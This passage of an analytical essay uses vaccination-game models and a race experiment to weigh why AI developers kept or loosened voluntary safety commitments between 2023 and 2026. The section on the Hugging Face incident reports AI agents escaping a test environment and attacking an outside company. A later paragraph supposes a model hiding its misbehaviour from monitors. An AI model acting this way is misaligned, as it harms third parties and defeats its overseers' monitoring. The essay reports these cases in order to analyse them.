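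Real AI companies have little of this machinery. A safety framework is a promise to the public that doesn't depend on a rival making the same promise, and Anthropic cannot slow OpenAI down if OpenAI breaks its promise. California's Senate Bill 53 is somewhat like the outside institution because it holds large developers to their own frameworks, but a developer can rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient. Companies that made a binding agreement with each other could also violate competition law. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance could shield them from that law in matters of safety.

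### The race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of volunteers recruited online played a similar race for money, each acting as a company. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

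Unsafe choices also earned more in every round, but a winner who had made them could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The loser faced no such risk. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, and for a winner who always did so, it was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

People were no safer at 90% than at 60%, although the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would be. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of unsafe choices after the first round was 56.4% at the 90% level and 55.8% at the 60% level. People's general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a separate choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

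At the 10% level, the share was 64.0%, which suggests that people do respond to risk when the difference is large. But the researchers added this group after seeing the first results. More than two-thirds of its members came from South Africa, compared with less than a quarter of the 60% group. The effect of the risk level was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for nationality and other differences between participants.

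People's choices were more closely related to what their opponent had just done. If the opponent had made an unsafe choice in the previous round, the odds that a participant would make one were more than twice as high, as one would expect if precautions are complements. The payoffs in each round cannot explain this, because unsafe development earned 1.4 units more than safe development whatever the opponent did. People may have been trying to keep up in the race for the prize, or they may have been retaliating. Copying is also common in experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players do best together by cooperating but each gains by betraying the other.

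This finding was exploratory, because the researchers looked for it after their predictions had failed. In another regression, which allowed some pairs to be less safe than others throughout, the link to the opponent's last move was much weaker and fell just short of significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from pairs that often chose unsafe development from start to finish.

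The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is even weaker. The link to position in the race was also exploratory. In the main analysis, being further ahead was associated with fewer unsafe choices in only one version of the regression, and only when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048). When the participant's own last choice had been unsafe and the opponent's safe, the estimate linked being further ahead to more unsafe choices.

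Researchers also can't easily run larger races by replacing the volunteers with AI systems. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game, including versions with three to five players. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, and rewording the game without changing its rules could change their choices. Adding more competitors had no consistent effect.

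The volunteers are a rough stand-in for companies. Two strangers playing for £2 over about ten rounds have no customers, regulators, safety staff or reputation to consider, while a company's decision usually passes through many people, including some whose job is to object. But the leaders of AI companies have far more to gain by winning, so they could well be more tempted to match a careless rival. The experiment is most useful as evidence that people may respond to a rival's conduct even when they know exactly how dangerous their own is. It cannot show what happens after a quiet period, because the volunteers knew the odds from the start and no setback could happen before the race was over. It also could not test premise 3, because a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk.

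## Copying others and learning from one's own record

Under Premise 4, actors move towards whichever choice has been giving better results, but the premise doesn't specify how they learn which choice that is. A parent might copy a neighbour who got lucky, rely on the fact that their own family has stayed healthy, or look at what happened to thousands of children. These ways of learning can lead to very different vaccination rates, even for the same disease and vaccine.

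### Copying people who got lucky

In Bauch's imitation equation, people switch at a rate proportional to the expected gain. Models that advance one flu season at a time almost always use a different formula, the Fermi rule, according to Xin, Gerberry and Just (2018), in *Open-Minded Imitation Can Achieve Near-Optimal Vaccination Coverage*. After each season, everyone picks another person at random and copies that person's choice with probability

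1 / (1 + e^(−KΔ))

Here Δ is how much better the other person did, and K is how strongly people respond to the difference. If both did equally well, the probability of copying is 50%. If K is near zero, people ignore results and copy about half the time. If K is very large, they nearly always copy anyone who did better, however small the difference.

Fu, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Behaviour on Social Networks*, simulated a flu-like disease and found that as people get better at copying success, vaccine uptake falls below the level that selfish but rational people would choose. This happens because people judge a choice by its result, which depends partly on luck. Someone who skipped the vaccine and stayed healthy did better than everyone who got vaccinated, even if the risk wasn't worth taking.

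This example uses invented numbers to show how large the effect can be. Suppose infection lowers a person's payoff by 1, a perfect vaccine lowers it by 0.1, and R₀ is 2.5, so that 60% uptake prevents an epidemic. Well-informed selfish people would stop getting vaccinated at 58% uptake, where a refuser has a 10% chance of infection. People who copy others may switch when a vaccinated person and a refuser meet. The refuser has done better by 0.1 if still healthy, but the vaccinated person has done better by 0.9 if the refuser was infected. The "pull" in the table is the chance that the worse-off person copies the better-off one, minus the chance of the reverse.

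| K | Pull towards refusing (healthy refuser) | Pull towards vaccinating (infected refuser) | Refusers' infection risk where uptake settles | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 42 points | 11% | 58% |
| 10 | 46 points | 100 points | 32% | 52% |
| 100 | 100 points | 100 points | 50% | 45% |

When K is 100, people notice who did better but not by how much. A healthy refuser who saved 0.1 therefore persuades as many people to refuse as an infected refuser, who lost ten times that amount, discourages from refusing. Uptake keeps falling until half of all refusers get infected. About 28% of the population then catches the disease each season, compared with 4% if everyone were selfish and well informed.

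In the 2011 simulations, strong imitation cut vaccination by up to 14% and made the epidemic up to four times as large, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccine vacuum* (2010). People who ignored their friends' results and stuck with their own decision did better on average.

Copying is less harmful in some social networks. Fu and colleagues found that when people copied only their contacts, uptake stayed high over a range of low vaccine costs, then fell sharply once the cost passed a threshold. But in *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, Ndeffo Mbah, Liu and colleagues (2012) found that when the vaccine's cost was low, copying raised uptake but still made epidemics larger, because refusers ended up next to other refusers.

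### How much depends on the formula

Xin and colleagues argue that the Fermi rule itself is responsible for the low uptake. They replaced the 1 in its denominator with a larger number, here called m:

1 / (m + e^(−KΔ))

This describes people who consider copying only with probability 1/m each season, but who then readily switch unless the other person did much worse. The paper's term for this is open-mindedness.

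Suppose K is 10 and m is 100 in the example above. A vaccinated person who considers copying a healthy refuser does so 99.6% of the time, and a healthy refuser who considers copying a vaccinated person does so 97% of the time. These switches nearly cancel out, so the small benefit of refusing has little effect. The large loss from infection still matters, because infected refusers almost always switch to vaccinating and vaccinated people copy them only about 1% of the time. Uptake settles at 59.5%, above the level that selfish, well-informed people would choose. Xin and colleagues prove that uptake can get as close to the herd immunity threshold as one likes if K is large enough and m is large enough relative to K.

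This shows that copying doesn't inevitably lead to low uptake, but it is weak evidence that real people avoid the problem. Xin and colleagues cite a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment with human players whose results fit a formula of this general shape. However, the fitted numbers correspond to an m of roughly 1.1 for switches from cooperation to betrayal and 0.5 for switches back, both far below 100. Xin and colleagues leave the question of how m relates to real decisions to later research.

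Whether people respond to small differences in outcome or only to large ones matters even more for AI developers than for flu. Skipping a safety test saves a developer some time on every release, whereas the disaster the test might have prevented is rare and severe. Developers that copied any rival who saved a few weeks would soon become careless. Developers that responded only to large differences would hardly react to the time saved, but during a long period without accidents they would have no large losses to react to either.

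The race model of Han and colleagues also uses the Fermi rule, but the developers in it compare average earnings, which already include the chance of disaster. Luck therefore doesn't affect whom they copy. Real developers see only what happened to a rival, so the model may underestimate how far carelessness spreads when disasters are rare.

### Twenty quiet rounds

Luck can also mislead actors who practise self-imitation, repeating whichever of their own choices turned out well. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit per round and prevents a disaster that costs 100 and otherwise has a 2% chance of happening. Skipping it saves 1 unit but loses 2 on average, so it is a bad choice. But the chance of getting through 20 rounds without a disaster is

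0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

Two-thirds of those who skip the precaution have therefore had no accidents after 20 rounds and have saved 20 units each. If they rely on their own record, they will keep skipping it. They remember that record accurately, and nobody else's precautions protected them.

Under an aspiration rule, by contrast, an actor keeps its current choice if the result is good enough and switches if it isn't, as *Optimal governance and implementation of vaccination programmes to contain the COVID-19 pandemic* explains. Its behaviour therefore depends on what it counts as good enough. In the example, an actor content with avoiding disaster would keep taking the precaution through any number of quiet rounds, because it never considers whether skipping would have cost less. An actor that wanted to spend nothing would drop the precaution at once. Arefin, Masaki and Tanimoto (2020) compared such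 rules with copying in *Vaccinating behaviour guided by imitation and aspiration*. Copying worked better when the cost of vaccination was low, but aspiration rules did more to keep people vaccinating when it was high.

In reinforcement learning, the actor keeps a running score for each option and usually picks the one with the higher score. Suppose the latest result counts for 10% of the new score and the old score for 90%. An actor that has always skipped the precaution without a disaster gives skipping a score of 0. One disaster lowers this to −10, below the precaution's score of −1, and the actor switches.

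The score for skipping then stays at −10, however long the calm lasts, because the actor no longer skips and gets no new results. The actor would have to skip 22 more times without a disaster before skipping looked better than the precaution again. This weakens the predicted decline, because an actor that learns only from its own choices may keep a precaution long after the danger has gone, unless it experiments.

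AI developers may experiment with less testing without meaning to. A company that shortens its tests to meet a deadline, and then has no accident, has learned something about testing less. If this happens often enough, the shorter tests could become normal even though nobody decided to lower the standard.

### High or low uptake under the same conditions

*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics of Network Vaccination and Hysteresis* (McWhorter and Fu, 2025) simulates people who learn in roughly this way. Each person has four neighbours and keeps a score for vaccinating and a score for refusing for each possible number of neighbours who vaccinate. An epidemic follows each round of decisions, and everyone then updates the score for the choice they made. The method, called Q-learning, also gives some weight to how good the person's next situation is likely to be.

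In one set of runs, people who started with no strategy learned to vaccinate at an average rate of 91.3%, just below the herd immunity threshold of 91.7%, so learning from experience doesn't always lead to low uptake. In other runs, most individuals came to vaccinate almost always or almost never. They also learned to free-ride by trial and error, with more of them refusing when their neighbours vaccinated.

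McWhorter and Fu then raised the cost of the vaccine relative to the cost of infection and lowered it again. Uptake stayed high for a while as the cost rose, but once uptake had fallen, it stayed low for a while as the cost came down. At some intermediate costs, uptake could be high or low, depending on what people had learned earlier. Fu and colleagues' 2025 simulations of imitation showed a similar pattern only when the vaccine was imperfect, but with Q-learning it appeared even when the vaccine was perfect.

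The loop appeared only when people nearly always chose the option with the higher score. With more randomness it vanished, presumably because people kept trying both options and noticed when conditions changed. McWhorter and Fu attribute the loop to memory but also describe it partly as slow learning, so the two levels might move closer together if people had more time to adjust.

They changed the cost of the vaccine, not the number of incidents, but a calm period could have a similar effect. If people come to think infection is less harmful, the relative cost of the vaccine rises even though its price doesn't. AI developers could then keep their safety practices after the fear that prompted them fades, but be slow to readopt them once they have dropped them. This could happen even without the competitive pressure that creates a tipping point.

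### Twelve companies instead of a million parents

Suppose each actor taking a precaution has a 5% chance of dropping it in a given year. Among a million parents, uptake would fall by almost exactly 5%. Among the twelve companies METR counted as having published frameworks, there is a 54% chance that none drops its framework, a 34% chance that one does, and a 12% chance that two or more do. A year in which one company or none dropped its framework would therefore be weak evidence about whether a decline had begun.

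This calculation wrongly treats the twelve companies as independent. AI developers all watch the same few leaders, whereas parents in different towns mostly copy different neighbours. If a leading company relaxed its tests, several others might follow within months. Having so few companies makes a decline more abrupt, with long periods of no change and then a large drop, though no more likely on average.

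A single stubborn company could also matter a great deal. In the 2025 simulations, Fu and colleagues made 2% of the population permanently averse to the vaccine, which was enough to make high uptake much more fragile. A single company is a much larger share of the industry than that. But a company that kept its precautions whatever its rivals did would help by preserving an example for others to copy, since copying alone cannot bring back a practice that everybody has dropped.

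### What rivals can see

To use the Fermi rule, a developer would have to know the payoffs of its rivals' choices, which are much harder to see than their policies. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, so a competitor can follow every change in the wording, but it can't see how much the safeguards cost. When Anthropic (2026) announced its revised policy, it said that it had put an earlier set of stricter safeguards in place "at reasonable costs", which is too vague to be much help in calculating a payoff.

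If rivals knew nothing about each other's results, they would copy each other almost at random. That wouldn't favour carelessness, so the predicted decline would be weaker. But developers are likely to see most of the benefit when a rival cuts its testing, and little of the danger. The rival may release a model sooner and win customers, which everyone can see. If the model then comes close to causing serious harm, the company that released it may be the only one to know.

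In the twenty-round example, a company that skips the precaution has a 67% chance of a clean record. If twelve companies all skip it and their risks are independent, the chance that all twelve have clean records is 0.8%, and on average four will have had a disaster. If they share their records, they will almost certainly learn that skipping is dangerous, but if each hides its failures, about two-thirds of them will think it is safe. Publishing incidents and near misses could therefore do more to sustain caution than publishing policies.

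Players in the laboratory race of Fernández Domingos and Han knew much more about each other than AI developers do. They could see their opponent's last choice, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. Once the analysis accounted for the opponent's last choice and the state of the race, a player's own last choice predicted little about the next one. Players seemed to react to their rival more than follow a habit, although those who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more unsafe choices later. The experiment isn't a good test of self-imitation, though, because setbacks came only at the end.

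### Harms that have never happened

An actor that learned only from results would never take a precaution against something that had never happened, because the precaution would take effort in every round and never appear to prevent anything. AI developers do take such precautions, as their early rules on biological weapons showed. Anthropic describes its framework as a way to deal with risks that don't yet exist when the policy is written.

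Such foresight weakens the predicted decline in voluntary safety, but it needs evidence that can be hard to get. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive.

Foresight can also lead a company to relax earlier than copying would. In an imitation model, others follow only after one company has relaxed and done well. But in its 2026 revision, Anthropic changed its promises because one developer might pause for safety while rivals went ahead, a situation that, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), had not yet arisen. If several companies expect each other to relax, they could all do so at about the same time.

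Learning from a disaster also requires that somebody survive it. People in the vaccination models recover from the disease and choose differently the next year, but an AI company that causes a disaster might go bankrupt. In the twenty-round example, about eight of the twelve careless companies would then be left, all with clean records, and a new company that copied them would learn to skip the precaution. The survivors could still learn from the four failures if they knew what had caused them. Nobody could learn from a catastrophe that destroyed the whole industry or did far worse. Such losses can prevent the recovery that follows the decline in the vaccination game, though they don't make the decline any faster.

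### Copying caution

Developers copy precautions too. Anthropic hoped that its framework would start a "race to the top", and the company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Some companies also began to use filters like Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons.

Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for this, and copying wasn't the only cause, because companies also made promises around the Seoul summit. Not all of them kept their promises. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies that had promised a framework but not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

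Still, the first framework was only months old when OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed, too soon for anyone to know whether it had prevented a disaster. Companies therefore more likely copied it because it looked responsible, or because they expected governments to ask for something similar. These reasons don't depend on recent incidents, so they could also sustain the frameworks when incidents are rare. But they give a company more reason to publish a policy than to spend money on the work behind it.

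Companies can also copy each other in weakening safety commitments. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic has also openly made some of its precautions depend on its rivals. It says it will aim to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If several companies adopted such a rule and could check each other's precautions, one company's improvement could lead the rest to improve. Without a way to check, each could wait indefinitely for the others to go first.

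## What AI developers did between 2023 and 2026

Free-riding, fading fear and competition each predict different behavior. A free-riding developer reduces its safety efforts when its rivals are careful, because their care already protects it. A developer whose fear is fading does so as incidents recede into the past, whatever its rivals are doing. A developer under competitive pressure does so when its rivals do, or when it expects them to, even if there was a serious incident recently.

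The most useful test is how a developer responds when a rival becomes careless. A developer that free-rides on its rivals' safety should become more careful because it has lost some of its protection, just as parents should vaccinate when their neighbours stop. A developer that worries about losing customers should become less careful. A developer whose fear of accidents has faded should not change, unless the careless rival has an accident that makes the news.

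### What incident counts can show

To test for fading fear, we need to know how often incidents happen, but the available counts measure this badly. The AI Incident Database's yearly total rose 55% from 2024 to 2025, so incidents have not stopped. But the total isn't adjusted for how much people used AI, so AI did not necessarily become 55% more dangerous.

Counts of misconduct by AI agents depend even more on who is looking. In the best-documented case, described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's agents first misused an internal system on 12 May 2026. OpenAI disclosed its part in the resulting break-in on 21 July, 70 days later, so a count made in June would have missed it. One of its teams had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security response in July did not know how significant it was.

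OpenAI then extended its monitoring, which makes later counts hard to compare with earlier ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents misbehave 100 times in a quarter and monitors cover 40% of what they do, so the company records 40 cases. If it doubles its monitoring and agents misbehave a third less often, it records 53 cases, even though the agents have improved. According to Forlini's October report, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misconduct by the middle of that month, most of them from May or June. A chart by publication date would therefore put the peak months too late.

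The right accident count also depends on the precaution. Filters that block requests for help with biological weapons guard against an attack, but Anthropic justifies its filters by what its models can do and cites no attack. There seem to have been no such attacks for as long as developers have taken precautions against them. This is the closest thing to a quiet period in the record so far, so fading fear predicts that developers should drop these filters first. Anthropic switched on its stricter version in May 2025 and promised in 2026 to maintain or improve it whatever its rivals did. That is evidence against fading fear, though a year and a half is short compared with the nine years that Gallagher's homeowners took to return to their old level of flood insurance.

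### Frameworks before any catastrophe

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, when language models were little more than chat programs. Other companies later published eleven more. No AI catastrophe preceded any of these frameworks, so recent incidents alone cannot explain why developers began adopting them.

Free-riding doesn't explain the spread of frameworks any better. Under free-riding, Anthropic's framework should have given its rivals slightly less reason to write their own, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed, as Anthropic had hoped. Anthropic also hoped that by the time models became much more dangerous, governments would help coordinate safeguards that no company could achieve alone. By adopting its framework partly so that others would do the same, Anthropic was treating precautions as complements.

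Still, this is only weak evidence for competition, because adopting a framework required little of a company in 2023. Frameworks consisted mostly of if-then promises. For instance, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would add stricter safeguards. Until then, it had to do little more than testing and paperwork, and Anthropic left the safeguards for the highest levels largely undefined. The Seoul summit and the prospect of regulation may also have encouraged adoption.

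The rules imposed larger burdens as models approached the thresholds, and Anthropic loosened several of them at about the time they began to constrain it. Anthropic disclosed that in 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records two more cases. In March 2025 the company dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. In May 2025, the month it switched on its stricter safeguards, it narrowed the matching security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model.

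Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For example, it said that frequent tests left its teams too little time for thorough ones, and that few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The revisions also added new danger thresholds, including one for models that speed up AI research, so its policy did not steadily weaken. But none of its reasons involved a rival or a period with few accidents. The burden of its precautions had changed, whereas the vaccination game treats that burden as constant. A developer can relax its safeguards because they have become more burdensome, even if it is as worried as ever and its rivals have not changed their behavior.

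### Clauses about careless rivals

In its first framework, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. It broadened this exception in October 2024, as Williams and Freund point out. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, and it would then press the US government to regulate. Anthropic still opened that version by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

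OpenAI added a similar clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its own requirements. It would have to announce the change, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. A month earlier, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had argued that a company post on safety favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). This burden of proof resembles the one Polidoro describes at NASA years after an accident.

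These clauses are strong evidence against free-riding. A free-rider would tighten its safeguards when a rival became careless, but both companies reserved the right to loosen theirs in that situation. Neither clause depends on the number of incidents, so they provide little evidence about fading fear.

Competition for customers is the obvious explanation for such a clause, but a developer could also write one because protection against AI-made weapons is a weakest-link good. It depends on the least protected model, so strict safeguards prevent little harm once a rival has released a model without them. A charity with no customers could write the clause for this reason, and OpenAI's condition about overall risk is consistent with it. A clause is also weaker evidence than an actual reduction in safeguards, because it shows only what a developer thinks it may need to do.

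### Anthropic's third version

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy started from strict safeguards and allowed the company to lower them if competitors did not match them. Version 3.0 starts from a lower level, and Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic will adopt the stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also dropped its pause commitment and weakened its security promises, but both changes concerned only future models.

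Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests of dangerous abilities had produced ambiguous results, which made it hard to persuade others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the safeguards that future models would need were beyond what any single company could provide. For example, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged security against the most capable state hackers to be "currently not possible".

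Free-riding doesn't fit any of this, because Anthropic complained that others were doing too little. The third reason is again the rising burden of precautions. Competition is the main argument in the policy itself, though Anthropic was responding to what its rivals might do rather than to anything they had done.

The lack of clear evidence of danger may have weakened Anthropic's policy indirectly, by leaving governments and other companies complacent. Anthropic had hoped that models reaching its thresholds would alarm them, but the models mostly did not. Nothing in these documents suggests that Anthropic itself felt safer. A parent in the vaccination game doesn't depend on other people's concern in this way, because a vaccine protects the child whether or not the government is worried about measles.

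The timing of one change looks suspicious. On 10 February, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to explain how it had dealt with the risk of misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend). Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a higher one.

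However, much of the work continued, and readers still got an analysis of roughly the same danger even though they lost a binding promise. Anthropic had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for each clearly stronger model, and it published one on the day it described the difficulty. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included a long argument about misalignment, stated the argument's limitations, and described internal monitoring.

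Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act, whereas a report calling the risk unacceptable would not get the same reaction if the company carried on. They also fault Anthropic for not correcting people who thought the pause commitment was binding. They say it could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing its most capable models.

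They came to accept the change partly because the alternatives looked worse. If Anthropic kept the commitment and honoured it, it would fall behind. If it kept the commitment and used the escape clause, it would have an incentive to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Anthropic says its old thresholds similarly gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. This is a good defence of being open about the change, but a less convincing defence of how far the change went, since Anthropic could have been just as open while making more of the firm promises that Williams and Freund suggest.

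The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December, according to Anthropic's policy page. Its appendix on competitors covers models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams. If Anthropic is clearly ahead in building such a model, it will delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case for safety, but only while it keeps a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it will match or exceed them, and delay until it can. Both written commitments make developers' safety efforts complements, since more care by other developers commits Anthropic to more of its own.

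In the appendix, Anthropic makes no such promise for a close race in which at least one rival is careless, which is the situation it worries about most. It says only that it would strongly consider pausing in that case.

The smaller changes since February strengthened some of the company's commitments and weakened others. In April the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee it, request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In July the company stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead promised them to at least 200 employees. It also promised to disclose, in general terms, when it had redacted a public report.

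### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated with each other and 684 of them attacked.

OpenAI was already monitoring many of its large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but it was not monitoring this test. The test also lacked protections that OpenAI applies to its customers' models. OpenAI does not say that it once had these safeguards and then dropped them. We can therefore learn from the incident how a developer responds to harm, but not whether a calm period had made OpenAI less careful.

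OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring. It then required monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as its existing GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. One large training run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller ones remained on hold, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

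OpenAI says it acted in response to the incident, which it calls a "warning shot", but it gives the abilities of its upcoming Astra model as a separate reason. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that Astra had come close to the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI also faced outside pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies demanded details, and the chief executive of Hugging Face asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Fear after the incident, foresight about Astra and public embarrassment all gave OpenAI reasons to act, so we can't separate their effects in this episode.

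Later steps at both companies had different stated reasons:

| 2026 | Step | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The incident |
| August | OpenAI widens its monitoring requirement | The incident and, separately, Astra's abilities |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| October | Anthropic brings in embedded evaluators | A plan for building AI more carefully |
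| November | Anthropic delays training by at least six weeks | A higher standard of safety, and expressly no incident |

Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but found that it fell short of the company's standards. The decision supports the idea that tests can keep a developer careful without an accident, though OpenAI may have taken a bad test result more seriously because of what happened in July.

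Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff such access, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations in mid-November. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September, had meanwhile encouraged similar steps across the industry. OpenAI may have been copying Anthropic or responding to government pressure, since either would have produced this sequence.

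### A delay that no incident forced

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, and would delay it further if necessary. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, according to Amodei, neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

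Anthropic did this while competition was close, which is evidence against the idea that developers relax whenever it is. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's policy also commits it to the least under those conditions. Nine months after weakening its commitments in February, the company did more than they required.

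The stated reason doesn't rule out incidents as a cause, though. Gallagher's dry towns reacted to floods elsewhere, and Anthropic had just seen a rival's agents attack another company. It also had evidence of danger from its own work. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. That doubling is close to one of the conditions for the automated research threshold in Anthropic's policy, though METR's measure is narrower.

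Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was also facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been its closest allies. OpenAI had become more careful since July. If precautions are complements, one developer's caution makes it easier for its rivals to be cautious, so OpenAI's caution might have made Anthropic's delay easier.

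The delay may also have cost less than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been listed for only eleven days, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But if investors do reward caution, the burden on developers is smaller than in the race models.

Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from someone with an obvious interest in the conclusion, but it describes how competition for job candidates who value such practices could raise standards even without recent accidents.

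### Did the new practices last?

OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin, and the company incurs this whether or not the monitors find anything. In late October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with several layers, from probes of a model's internal activity to automated investigators and human responders. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still included monitoring and incident disclosure in the company's approach.

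That was four months after the company disclosed its role in the break-in. In the towns Gallagher studied, insurance cover was still rising four months after a flood. These months show that OpenAI responded, but they are too early to test for a decline caused by fading fear, which would probably not appear until 2027 or later.

Better models may weaken the case for monitoring before fading memories of accidents do. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it reported that the model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. If that trend continues, the same 20% will produce fewer and fewer alerts. OpenAI could reasonably cut some monitoring if its agents really had become safer. But a model that had learned to hide its misbehaviour would also produce fewer alerts, and a manager looking for savings might not check which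 had happened.

Anthropic has kept two of its smaller promises so far. In February 2026 it promised to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, and the August report came about six months after the first. It also set a goal of finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it offers rewards for finding them. It met that goal on 6 October, almost three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), though the company judged its own success. Meeting a research goal once is also easier than keeping up a routine, which is what fading fear would threaten.

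### Scoring the explanations

| Episode | Free-riding | Fading fear | Competition | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks spread, 2023–25 | Against | Against | Weakly for | Low initial cost, summit promises, expected laws |
| Clauses about rivals, 2024–25 | Against | No bearing | For | One company's safeguards achieve little if a rival has none |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Against | Weakly for, through politics | For | Rising cost of safeguards, ambiguous tests |
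| OpenAI's response to its incident | No bearing | For the rise, too early for a fall | Weakly against | Astra's abilities, outside pressure |
| Anthropic's training delay | Weakly against | Unclear | Mixed | A rival's incident, faster progress, critics, investors |

Competition is the better-supported explanation, but most of the support comes from what companies wrote. Their conduct supports it less, since both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted delays in 2026 that a simple race would have discouraged. The evidence is also limited to five episodes from a handful of companies that watch each other, and the last four come from two companies that publish a great deal about their reasons. A company that quietly stopped testing would not appear in the table.

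The table has no column for the explanation that developers loosen safeguards as those safeguards become more burdensome, although it fits several of Anthropic's revisions at least as well as competition does. The two explanations are hard to separate because a safeguard that takes a month is a greater burden when a rival is a month behind. The changes of 2024 and early 2025 are the best evidence for burden alone, since Anthropic didn't mention rivals in its stated reasons for them.

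### Practices that the law now holds in place

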